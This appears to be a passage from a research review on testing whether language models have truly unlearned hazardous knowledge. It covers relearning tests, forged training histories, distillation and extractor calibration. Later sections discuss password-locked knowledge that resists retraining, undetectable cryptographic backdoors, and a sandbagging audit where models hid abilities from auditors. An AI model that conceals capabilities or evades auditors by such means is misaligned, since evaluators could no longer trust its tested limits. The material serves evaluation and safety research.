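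Their theorem says that after *T* steps of relearning, the share of the change that has been reversed along a given direction is approximately

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where *c* is a positive constant. The number of steps needed to reverse all but a share δ of the change is therefore about

*T* = ln(1/δ)/(*c*σ²).

The number of steps needed to reverse a given fraction of the change in a direction is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction. If *c*σ² is 0.1 for a high-variance direction, reversing 90% of the change takes ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 steps. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it takes about 2,300 steps, and the first 23 reverse only about 2% of the change.

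This variance belongs to the directions that unlearning changed. The theorem doesn't locate the knowledge itself, and it predicts the recovery of activations rather than correct answers. It also relies on several assumptions:

- Small changes to the weights have a roughly linear effect on the activations, and the effect is about equally strong in every direction.
- The relearning texts vary along the same main directions as the texts the model was supposed to forget.
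- The training signal from the relearning texts is also strongest in those directions.

The first assumption is most plausible for short training runs, but the theorem's most striking prediction concerns runs of thousands of steps. The proof also moves from the strength of the training signal to the exponential formula with little explanation. The result is better treated as a rough scaling rule than as a guarantee like Bellare and Goldreich's.

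The experiments support the general idea. Xiao and colleagues redirected unlearning towards low-variance directions, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the forgotten cybersecurity material and tested it on the rest. With one existing unlearning method alone, accuracy returned to 55.8%, close to the original 57.6%. Adding an earlier technique for resisting relearning reduced this to 37.2%, and also redirecting the changes lowered it to 31.6%.

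An evaluator who sees a flat curve over a small budget therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is relearning it slowly because of the way the developer suppressed it. Xiao and colleagues argue that some of the changes may resist any amount of fine-tuning on related text, because the training signals from different examples cancel out. If so, a longer run wouldn't settle the question, but a different kind of extractor might.

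### Choosing the effort and reporting it

Evaluators have no standard for how much elicitation effort to apply. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They also note that researchers measure effort in tokens, training steps, computation or human work, which makes results hard to compare.

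The choice of effort level often reflects what a test is for. METR aims to measure what someone could reach with moderate effort, which suits a general assessment of a model. OpenAI based its budget on an imagined attacker, which better suits a decision about publishing weights because it makes clear whom the company was worried about. O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compared their attacks with earlier studies and used more steps and more distinct examples than any of them. That is a sensible way to show progress, but an attacker has no reason to limit their effort to what earlier researchers used.

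Whatever budget evaluators choose, they should report enough detail for readers to judge how hard they tried. They should be especially careful to report where the training data came from, how good the demonstrations were, what they cost, and whether any of the data overlap with the test. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in their training data, so they could no longer use those questions to test the fine-tuned model.

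The budget should include failed runs and the search for good training settings, since Casper and colleagues warn that results can be sensitive to them. The control should get the same search. The report should also give both models' scores at every budget tested and the variation between repeated runs. O'Brien and colleagues ran each fine-tuning attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only a small set of added ones.

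When an extractor finds no hazardous knowledge, the most useful further evidence is that the same extractor works on a model with a known hidden ability. An evaluator could lock a harmless skill behind a password in a copy of the model and report how much of the skill the extractor recovers. If the extractor recovers 95% of the locked skill but finds no virology knowledge, that is stronger evidence that the model has none than if it had recovered only 20%.

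Full disclosure can conflict with safety, because an exact account of a successful extraction would also let others repeat it. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their training and kept the fine-tuned weights private. Developers could give the remaining details in confidence to an outside evaluator, who could then check how thorough the test was.

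## Judging a claim that knowledge has been unlearned

A developer who says that a model has unlearned virology may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

- *Equivalence*: the model is as it would be if the developer had never trained it on certain data.
- *Removal*: the weights no longer contain the information.
- *Suppression*: the information is harder to get out of the model than it used to be.

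Suppose the developer deletes ten papers that state a dangerous fact and retrains the model from scratch on the remaining data. The new model satisfies equivalence by construction, but if a textbook in that data also states the fact, the model still learns it, so there is no removal. Another method might achieve removal without equivalence by erasing the fact but also ruining the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry, which retraining would have left intact. Refusal training can at most suppress the fact.

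Equivalence comes from privacy law, under which people can ask companies to delete their data, and it fits hazardous knowledge less well. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that researchers who want to remove an ability work from examples that illustrate it, which need not come from the model's training data. Ataee and Triantafillou use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data and "unlearning" for removing a broader concept, and they put WMDP under unlearning. For someone worried about misuse, removal and suppression matter most, although a retrained model is still the best control for testing them.

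### Two histories for the same weights

Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. Formal definitions of equivalence therefore compare probabilities. In the version given by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, unlearning matches retraining within the tolerances ε and ζ if, for every set *S* of possible weights,

Pr[unlearned weights in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained weights in *S*] + ζ,

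and the same holds with the two swapped. If ε is 0.1, ζ is zero and retraining lands in *S* 20% of the time, unlearning must do so between about 18% and 22% of the time. When both tolerances are zero, the probabilities are identical, which researchers call exact unlearning.

An auditor with only one model can't check a statement about all the models that two procedures might have produced. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) therefore describes definitions that rest on such statements as generally not auditable. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even weights identical to those of a retrained model would not prove that the developer had left the data out.

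Thudi and colleagues' argument relies on how training works. Each training step computes a change to the weights for every example in a small batch, then applies the average. Suppose two examples give changes of 2 and 6 to some weight, so the step changes it by 4. Two other examples that give 3 and 5 would change it by the same amount. A developer who wants to hide the use of an example can therefore edit the training record, replacing every batch that contained the example with a different batch that has nearly the same effect. They call this forging. The weights now have two consistent histories, one with the example and one without it. Under a definition based only on weights, the model has unlearned the example even though nobody has changed the model.

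Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a chosen image, they searched for substitute batches without it. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitute step typically gave weights within about one millionth of the originals. When they drew all the substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the difference stayed below one ten-thousandth. They also proved that forging gets easier as batches grow.

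The proof assumes that the substitutes come from the same distribution as the original data, which is reasonable for one image of a 7 among thousands but much less so for a whole subject. If a developer has to find substitutes for every virology paper, the remaining text may contain nothing that would push the weights in the same direction. Forged steps are also inexact, so a strict enough check might expose them. Thudi and colleagues expect an arms race between forgers and auditors.

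Even so, the argument implies that a developer claiming equivalence has to prove that a particular procedure ran on particular data. One way to do this is verifiable computation, which lets outsiders confirm that a calculation ran as stated. The same applies to "certified" unlearning methods. Their mathematical guarantees cover an algorithm, so someone still has to check that the developer used it.

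Forging is a smaller problem for removal and suppression. A false history might fool a privacy regulator, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so an extractor can recover as much knowledge from them as before.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The most developed test for removal comes from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, which begins with a definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the training text would have been different, and so would the trained weights. After complete removal, the weights should not differ in any predictable way. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after training and *U* the unlearning process. Removal is complete if and only if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

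*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0.

If 1948 and 1949 were equally likely beforehand, the original weights could hold one bit of information about the answer. Someone who could guess the year correctly 75% of the time by examining the unlearned weights would show that at least 0.19 bits remained. The definition applies only to questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge.

It is also stricter than safety requires. Weights encrypted with a key that no longer exists would fail it, even though an attacker couldn't use them. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to access might be sufficient, but they prefer the stricter aim because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

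Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, so they estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, and split them at random into a set *T* of 628 and a set *V* of 157.
2. Unlearn all 785.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on *T*.
4. Test it on *V*.

Unlearning treated the facts in *T* and *V* alike. If it only taught the model to withhold them, retraining on *T* may also stop it withholding the facts in *V*. Because *T* contains no information about *V*, the retraining can't have taught the model the answers, so high accuracy on *V* means that the information was still in the weights.

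Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that success would not depend on a single format. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on random incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which makes the unwanted text less likely while keeping other text likely. They measured

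recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining).

Among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material, the rate for pretrained facts was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Retraining still brought back most of the historical years after RMU had been applied so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

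The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, which scores 25% on these questions. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%, but a model that knew nothing would still have a rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the rate from 89% to 82%. The correction would not make any of these methods look successful, but it matters when recovery rates are low.

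#### The birthday exception

A fourth set of facts, random names with random birth years, gave a different result. Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model these facts by fine-tuning. RMU again left a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answers brought it below 35%. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on *V*. If the original model scored 90%, a model that knew none of the birthdays would therefore have a recovery rate of about 35%. By this test, gradient difference and random incorrect answers seem to have removed nearly all of the knowledge.

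In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining had recovered the facts after every method, but the list contained some names more than once, with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger corrected the list, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on facts that evaluators have planted by fine-tuning, such as TOFU's invented authors, can make an unlearning method look better than it is. They had only one such dataset, though, and random birthdays also differ from real facts because nothing else in the model connects to them.

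The birthdays were also the only facts with a reported control model. For the other facts, we have to rely on the independence of *T* and *V* instead. That is convincing for historical dates, because knowing when Pac-Man was released doesn't help anyone date a Spanish coronation. It is less convincing for WMDP, where retraining may also teach a model to exploit patterns in the answer options.

#### Hiding facts on purpose

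To check that retraining can find information that is certainly there, Deeb and Roger built a model in which it was hidden. They taught the model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then trained it to unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The facts still had to be in the first half, which had not changed. They also trained the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so that the unlearning would hide particular facts instead of the whole subject.

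Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays that weren't hidden was 82%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the other hidden birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge hidden by at least one selective method. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering one fact would then not help uncover the others.

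#### Why not use probes or relearning time?

Deeb and Roger found two existing tests inadequate. Probes read activations, so they can miss information that remains in the weights. For example, probes found little in models treated with RMU, yet people have jailbroken such models.

Relearning time, the number of fine-tuning steps before the knowledge returns, has no obvious baseline. If it takes 20 steps, an evaluator can't tell whether fine-tuning recovered knowledge the model still had or taught it again from scratch. Some developers also use techniques that deliberately slow fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tried their own test on one of these, RepNoise, and with a wide search over training settings they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. With a narrower search, an evaluator might have concluded that the information was gone.

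Their test also has a serious gap, because it does not work for skills. To test whether a model has unlearned programming, an evaluator would need programming exercises that teach nothing useful for the others. For the same reason, they discarded WMDP questions that depend on skill, such as working out what a piece of code returns, along with apparent duplicates. Only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions remained. Many of the discarded questions were among the closest to what an attacker would want a model to do.

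### When little comes back

If a model regains little accuracy after fine-tuning, the developer may have removed the knowledge, but there are less flattering explanations. Ataee and Triantafillou gave the same relearning test to 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each of which had gone through a different unlearning method on WMDP. They also measured how far each method had changed the model's sensitivity to its own weights, meaning how strongly small changes in the weights affect its predictions on a given text. They did this for hazardous text, for harmless text on neighbouring subjects, and for general text. The versions fell into three groups:

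| Effect of unlearning on sensitivity | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large for hazardous text, small for general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large even for general text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 points |

The methods in the top row had removed nothing, so there was nothing to regain. Those in the bottom row had wrecked the model. A report that gave only the last column would make both groups look successful. Evaluators can avoid this by also reporting the scores before and after unlearning and the model's performance on ordinary tasks. They should also compare the accuracy regained with the accuracy lost. DPO had reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions by only 9% of its original value, so there was little to regain.

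Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one small budget, about 63 updates, and they draw conclusions about how the methods rank, not about how well any of them would withstand a determined attacker. They also found that a method's effect depends on the model. By their measure, RMU barely changed Qwen3-32B, but on Zephyr-7B it changed neighbouring subjects at least as much as the hazardous ones. A developer therefore can't support a claim about one model with the same method's results on another.

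### The wording of the relearning data

The result of a relearning test also depends on which harmless data the evaluator chooses. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that data on a related topic restore the most unlearned knowledge. But in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noted that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models had received more updates than others. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best result at any point in training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter.

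They then tested topic and wording separately. They made a model forget ten invented authors from TOFU, and counted the knowledge as recovered if the model gave an author's full name exactly. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors. The questions in the second set were almost twice as similar to the test questions as those in the first (0.45 compared with 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many characters one would have to edit).

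With all three unlearning methods, the similarly worded questions about other authors brought back more names than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, even though they contained the forgotten names. The questions about other authors restored forgotten names within a few updates without containing them, so those names must have come from the weights.

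Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", repeated in the answers to the full-name questions. Unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the name, so relearning the phrase from other authors let the model produce the name again. When they paraphrased the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, the phrase and the name were suppressed more evenly, and after 50 unlearning steps the same relearning set recovered nothing. The model also kept more of its other knowledge.

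This evidence is strongest for rigid, artificial questions. On WMDP, the related and unrelated datasets differed much less in wording. An evaluator should still include relearning data that copy the form of the test questions, as Deeb and Roger's test does by design. A developer who fine-tunes only on articles about the same subject may be running a weak test.

### Training a fresh model on the old one's answers

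Deeb and Roger found that relearning time lacked a baseline, and Lee and colleagues supply one. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a control model of the same design on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. For further comparison, they trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the control in the same way.

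All three models now behaved alike. But when they were fine-tuned on Korean, the one that had once known it relearned it much faster than the control, while the one that had started from random weights learned it at about the control's speed. An experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted abilities, gave the same pattern. This is strong evidence that matching a retrained model's outputs does not establish that a model is equivalent to it or that the ability has been removed. The results also show that an evaluator can test for a skill without independent facts by using a control model to measure how fast the skill can be learned from nothing, though building such a control for a large model is expensive.

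The experiment suggests a better way to unlearn. A developer can first suppress the unwanted ability by an ordinary method and then train a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one (distillation). The fresh model learns the abilities its teacher displays but tends not to acquire the suppressed one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation was less effective when the first step had worked poorly. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU only partly suppressed the teacher's multiplication and division and also weakened its addition and subtraction, so the student was less resistant to relearning.

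Training a fresh model costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × (suppressed weights) + αβ × (random noise),

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. With α at zero nothing changes, and with both at 1 the model starts from scratch. More damage made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched perfect data filtering at 60–80% of the cost of retraining.

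The results on WMDP are weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, set α to only 0.25, and repaired the model with an amount of text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. Relearning slowed in every configuration, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. They blame the short repair, an explanation that is plausible but untested at the scale of a commercial model.

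Distillation doesn't give strict equivalence. In the language and arithmetic experiments, the distillation text still included the unwanted material, although the student learned to match its teacher's predictions on that text rather than the text itself. The teacher had once learned the material, and its predictions could pass some information to the student. A claim of removal after distillation therefore needs the same tests as any other.

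### When someone has kept the earlier model

*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang et al., 2025) shows that even exact unlearning, in which the new model is never trained on the deleted data, can make those data easier to extract for someone who also has the earlier model. The two models differ only because of the deleted data, so their differences indicate what those data were.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on a collection of text, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point with 10% of the collection left out. They gave an extractor the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often it produced the second half exactly. These are the results for text from WMDP:

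| Model | New version alone | Earlier version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new versions alone revealed almost nothing, as expected from equivalence. Comparing the two versions nearly tripled the amount extracted for Phi-1.5 and increased it by half for Llama 2. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, the later version of the paper, describes the setting more narrowly, as one where both models' output probabilities are available.

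Under the working definition, the earlier model counts as advice, so these results do not show that the new weights contain the deleted text. An evaluator could check how much the new version contributes by replacing it with another model that never saw the data. If extraction worked equally well, the earlier model would alone account for the results. The experiment removed only fine-tuning data, so the models kept whatever they had learned about the same subjects in pretraining.

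Comparing a model before and after unlearning creates a new privacy risk, because a deletion request can draw attention to what someone wanted deleted. When the knowledge is hazardous, the earlier model itself is a bigger worry than the comparison. Unlearning can make a new release safer, but anyone who downloaded the earlier model still has a copy with all the original knowledge and can use it directly.

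### A checklist for the three claims

Evidence for *equivalence* should include:

- a training record that outsiders can verify, covering pretraining as well as fine-tuning, with the data in question absent throughout;
- for an approximate method, a stated mathematical guarantee and proof that the developer ran the method it covers.

Similar outputs do not support this claim, and neither do similar weights.

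Evidence for *removal* should include:

- for facts, accuracy near that of an ignorant control on *V* after retraining on *T*, using independent facts that the model learned in pretraining;
- for skills, relearning no faster than a control model that never had the skill;
- several kinds of relearning data, including some that copy the wording of the test;
- a demonstration that the same procedure recovers facts from a model known to be hiding them;
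- normal performance on neighbouring and general subjects, to rule out a damaged model.

Evidence for *suppression* should include:

- scores before and after unlearning, at a stated access level and budget;
- the number of documents, training steps and dollars it took to bring the knowledge back;
- a statement of whether earlier versions of the model are available to the people the developer is worried about.

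## What a failed extraction does and does not prove

Under the working definition, a model possesses a piece of knowledge if at least one extractor within the budget reaches the required margin. Showing that the model lacks the knowledge therefore means showing that every such extractor would fall short. An evaluator who has tried fifty extractors without success has not shown that the rest would also fail.

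Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a completed task shows that a model can do at least that much, but no result shows that it can do no more, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in its original test. Another team then built better tools around the same model, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls it common knowledge that tests establish only a lower bound on capability.

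Successful extractions also need careful interpretation, because a score can rise for other reasons. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, auditors had up to 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were hiding abilities, using prompts and probes. They classified one model correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two that were underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, they got two right. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both underperforming models. It also raised the scores of some harmless ones, so an extractor's success proves possession only after the evaluator has subtracted the baseline.

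Attackers also get more chances than evaluators. Suppose 100 groups work independently, and each has a 5% chance of finding a working extractor. The chance that at least one group finds one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and that group can share it with the rest. Barnett and Thiergart therefore think tests for misuse can work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Once a developer publishes the weights, attackers have essentially the same access to the model as evaluators.

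### A fact stored as ciphertext

Suppose a model's weights contain a 400-character laboratory note, encrypted with a random 128-bit key, and the model decrypts the note whenever the key appears in the prompt. Three things are then true of the same weights:

- *The weights determine the note.* Someone with unlimited time could try every key and keep the one that gave readable text. For a note this long, there would almost certainly be only one.
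- *No efficient procedure finds the note without the key.* There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion of them per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to get through them all.
- *Anyone with the key can read the note at once.*

The working definition reconciles these by treating the key as advice. Without the key, every realistic extractor has a margin of zero, so the model lacks the knowledge. With the key, an extractor succeeds on this model and fails on a control model that has no ciphertext, so its margin is 100 percentage points. The key alone reveals nothing about the note, so subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the key's contribution.

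The key is 16 bytes long and the note is 400, so most of the note must have come from the weights. If the key were as long as the note, anyone able to pass on the key could just as easily pass on the note, and the model would add little to the danger. If the ciphertext holds only a very short fact, such as a two-digit temperature, a vast number of keys decrypt it to each possible number, so even an unlimited search couldn't determine which number is right.

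The verdict therefore depends on who has the key, so an evaluator has to decide whom to suspect. A company worried about outsiders might assume that they don't have the key, but it can't recall published weights, so the key would have to stay secret for as long as the note was dangerous. The company could have created the key, so a regulator judging its claim should assume that the company has a copy unless there is good evidence that it doesn't. The model may also be able to work out the key itself, for instance if the trigger is some sign that it is no longer being tested.

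### A password that survives retraining

Fabien Roger, who devised the retraining test for removal with Aghyad Deeb, has described a hypothetical case in which the test would fail. A developer finds a way to make a model resist fine-tuning and uses it to make the model forget hazardous facts on every prompt except those that contain a password. An evaluator who doesn't know the password retrains the model on some of the facts, finds accuracy near chance on the others, and concludes that the information is gone. The developer can still retrieve all of it by typing the password.

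The password-locked models in published experiments were easier cases, because fine-tuning usually unlocked them. Roger thinks it is hopeless to try to make a model resist fine-tuning by someone with full access and decent resources, and every technique he knew of had failed against some variation in the training method. If he is right, the scenario can't arise, as his test requires.

If a technique can hide facts from the retraining test in a model with a planted password, it can presumably also hide them in a model without one. Roger says he would then fear the information was still there. One response would be to ask anyone who proposes a new unlearning method to build a second version with a password. If the password brings back facts that retraining can't, passing the retraining test is weak evidence that the method removes information.

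### What obfuscation implies

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in ordinary software. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. Ideally, having the code would be no more useful than being able to run the program. If developers could obfuscate any model this well, an investigator with access to the weights could learn nothing more than they could by prompting the model.

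*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) proved that no method can rewrite every program so that having its code is no more useful than being able to run it. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the paper describes programs whose source code anyone can efficiently reconstruct from any working version, but someone who can only run them can't learn even one particular bit of that code. This gives an auditor a good reason to ask for a model's weights, and it shows how little a failure with prompts alone may prove. But Barak and colleagues admit that the programs are somewhat contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone can read the secrets out of a given model.

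They left open whether a weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, was possible. It guarantees only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to achieve it for all programs of reasonable size, provided that four cryptographic problems are as hard as they assume. Suppose one program has a secret in code that never runs, and another of the same size is identical except for filler in that place. After obfuscation, no efficient auditor could tell them apart. This rules out a general procedure for certifying from code alone that a program was built without some secret. But the secret in this example is harmless, because any efficient way of extracting it could also be used to tell the two programs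 apart. Under the working definition, the obfuscated program therefore doesn't possess it.

A program that reveals something in response to one special input is more worrying. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. An attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger, and produces a second version that gives a different answer on the trigger but almost always agrees with the original elsewhere. The defender gets the complete code of one version and one input, and has to decide whether they are the altered version and its trigger. If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip for programs in general, even though the input is the trigger in half of the cases.

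### What undetectable backdoors imply

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour for whoever has the key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories:

| | If the auditor can only run the model | If the auditor also has the weights |
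|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| What no efficient auditor can do | Find an input on which the original and the altered model differ | Tell an altered model from an honest one |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices or networks are hard |
| Can the backdoor survive further training? | Yes | Left open |

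Neither result is enough for Roger's scenario. A backdoor that survives training may be visible to someone who inspects the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the kind hidden in the weights survives training. They also studied backdoors that change a classification, and a changed classification is much less to hide than a body of virology knowledge.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to deeper networks under some restrictions, including that the first layer is a fixed, random compression of the input. A dishonest trainer can obtain a secret that turns any input into a very different one with almost the same output. Tampering barely changes the statistical distribution of the weights, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have little chance of detecting it. Honestly trained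 networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs. An exhaustive search would find them, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient search can. The dishonest trainer's advantage comes almost entirely from knowing the secret, and inspecting the weights can't reveal who knows it.

### How far this applies to language models

These theorems show that some models, mostly ones deliberately built to do so, could defeat an auditor, but none of the theorems is about a language model that stores hazardous facts. Bogdanov and colleagues describe backdoors based on indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical. Christiano and colleagues think their own construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, and interpreting ordinary networks is already a research field.

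The usual way of training models also limits what a dishonest developer can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers models trained to react to any input that satisfies a secret rule, where the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. Because this training learns the rule from the examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way, and a rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model like this. Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion weights. For a simple rule, the backdoor worked with 86–94% accuracy and the defender reconstructed the rule with 85–93% accuracy. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

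That is little help against a single password, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour and, as Kaneko notes, access to the weights doesn't by itself provide them. An automated search for triggers found good enough examples when the rule required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but most runs failed when it required ten. The search was also given the response to look for. The theorem doesn't cover a developer who writes a mechanism directly into the weights, as Andis Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 for a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

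The theorems therefore matter most when the evaluator distrusts the developer. If the model was trained honestly, they still justify caution about what a failed extraction proves, but they give no reason to expect that the model's knowledge is hidden cryptographically.

### Evidence about how the model was made

An evaluator can sometimes argue that a model lacks knowledge or a capability without testing for it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the deliberately trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data are enough to show that it can't process audio. For hazardous knowledge, the closest equivalent is a model that never saw the material, such as those that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered text. Better extractors don't undermine this kind of argument, but it is undermined if the filter missed some of the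 material or if the model can work out a missing fact from what remains.

A developer whom the evaluator doesn't trust would also have to prove how the model was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their backdoors can be planted in the weights by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof would have to cover those numbers too. The client could supply them, the developer could prove that it had drawn them fairly, or several servers could generate them together. Such a proof takes considerably more work than training honestly, and it assumes that the client can specify the training procedure, which is unrealistic when the developer's main contribution is knowing how to train the model.

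Partial access to the training process may still help a defender. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training data and other records might reveal a trigger despite obfuscation. In their construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily find the trigger.

### Costs instead of absence

A developer who can't show that knowledge is absent can instead say what it costs to extract, but the same asymmetry applies to costs. If someone recovers the knowledge for $500, the true cost is at most $500. If a $10,000 attempt fails, another method might still succeed for $50. A defensible claim therefore describes the search, for example that three specialists with the weights spent 1,000 hours and the cheapest extraction they found cost $40,000. The claim also needs a date, because extraction methods improve while published weights stay the same.

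Developers can deliberately make unlearned knowledge harder to recover. When Lee and colleagues damaged and repaired unlearned models, resistance to relearning in the language experiment rose roughly in line with the damage, and discarding a fifth of the old weights made a noticeable difference. In arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only when about 55% were discarded. A developer could use curves like these to decide how much resistance is worth the expense, but they apply only to relearning methods that someone has tried.

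Claims about how much effort extraction takes are well suited to assessing misuse risk because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, the only abilities that matter for misuse are those people can elicit. These claims are most convincing when the potential misusers are amateurs. Evaluators may not be able to match a state's resources and expertise, and they can't easily estimate either because the relevant information is classified.

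### Calibrating an extractor with planted facts

How much a failure proves depends on how often the extractor misses knowledge the model has. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain fact, and the extractor never produces a fact that a model lacks. If the extractor misses 5% of the facts that models do have, a failure lowers the probability to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. If the extractor misses 80%, the probability falls only to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

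The evaluator can estimate the extractor's miss rate by planting harmless facts in a copy of the model and trying to extract them. If the evaluator plants 60 facts and the extractor recovers them all, then by the rule of three the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the extractor's miss rate is below 3/60, or 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who might otherwise conclude that a complication never happens because it didn't occur in a run of operations. To lower the limit to 1%, the extractor would have to recover about 300 facts without a miss. If it missed two of the 60, the limit would rise to about 10%.

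The calculation treats the 60 facts as independent trials, which they may not be. If the evaluator plants ten facts in each of six models, and the extractor recovers either all ten facts in a model or none, there are only six independent trials. Even if the extractor recovered every fact, its miss rate could then be as high as 39%.

The evaluator must also confirm that each fact is in the model, without using the extractor being tested. Otherwise a miss might only mean that the model never learned the fact. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes one way to do this, using tasks that a model can do well only by using its secret. The trained models did about as well on these tasks as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt. For two of the three types of model, the researchers also diluted the small training sets with ten times as much unrelated conversation, so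 that artificial traces of training wouldn't make the secrets too easy to find.

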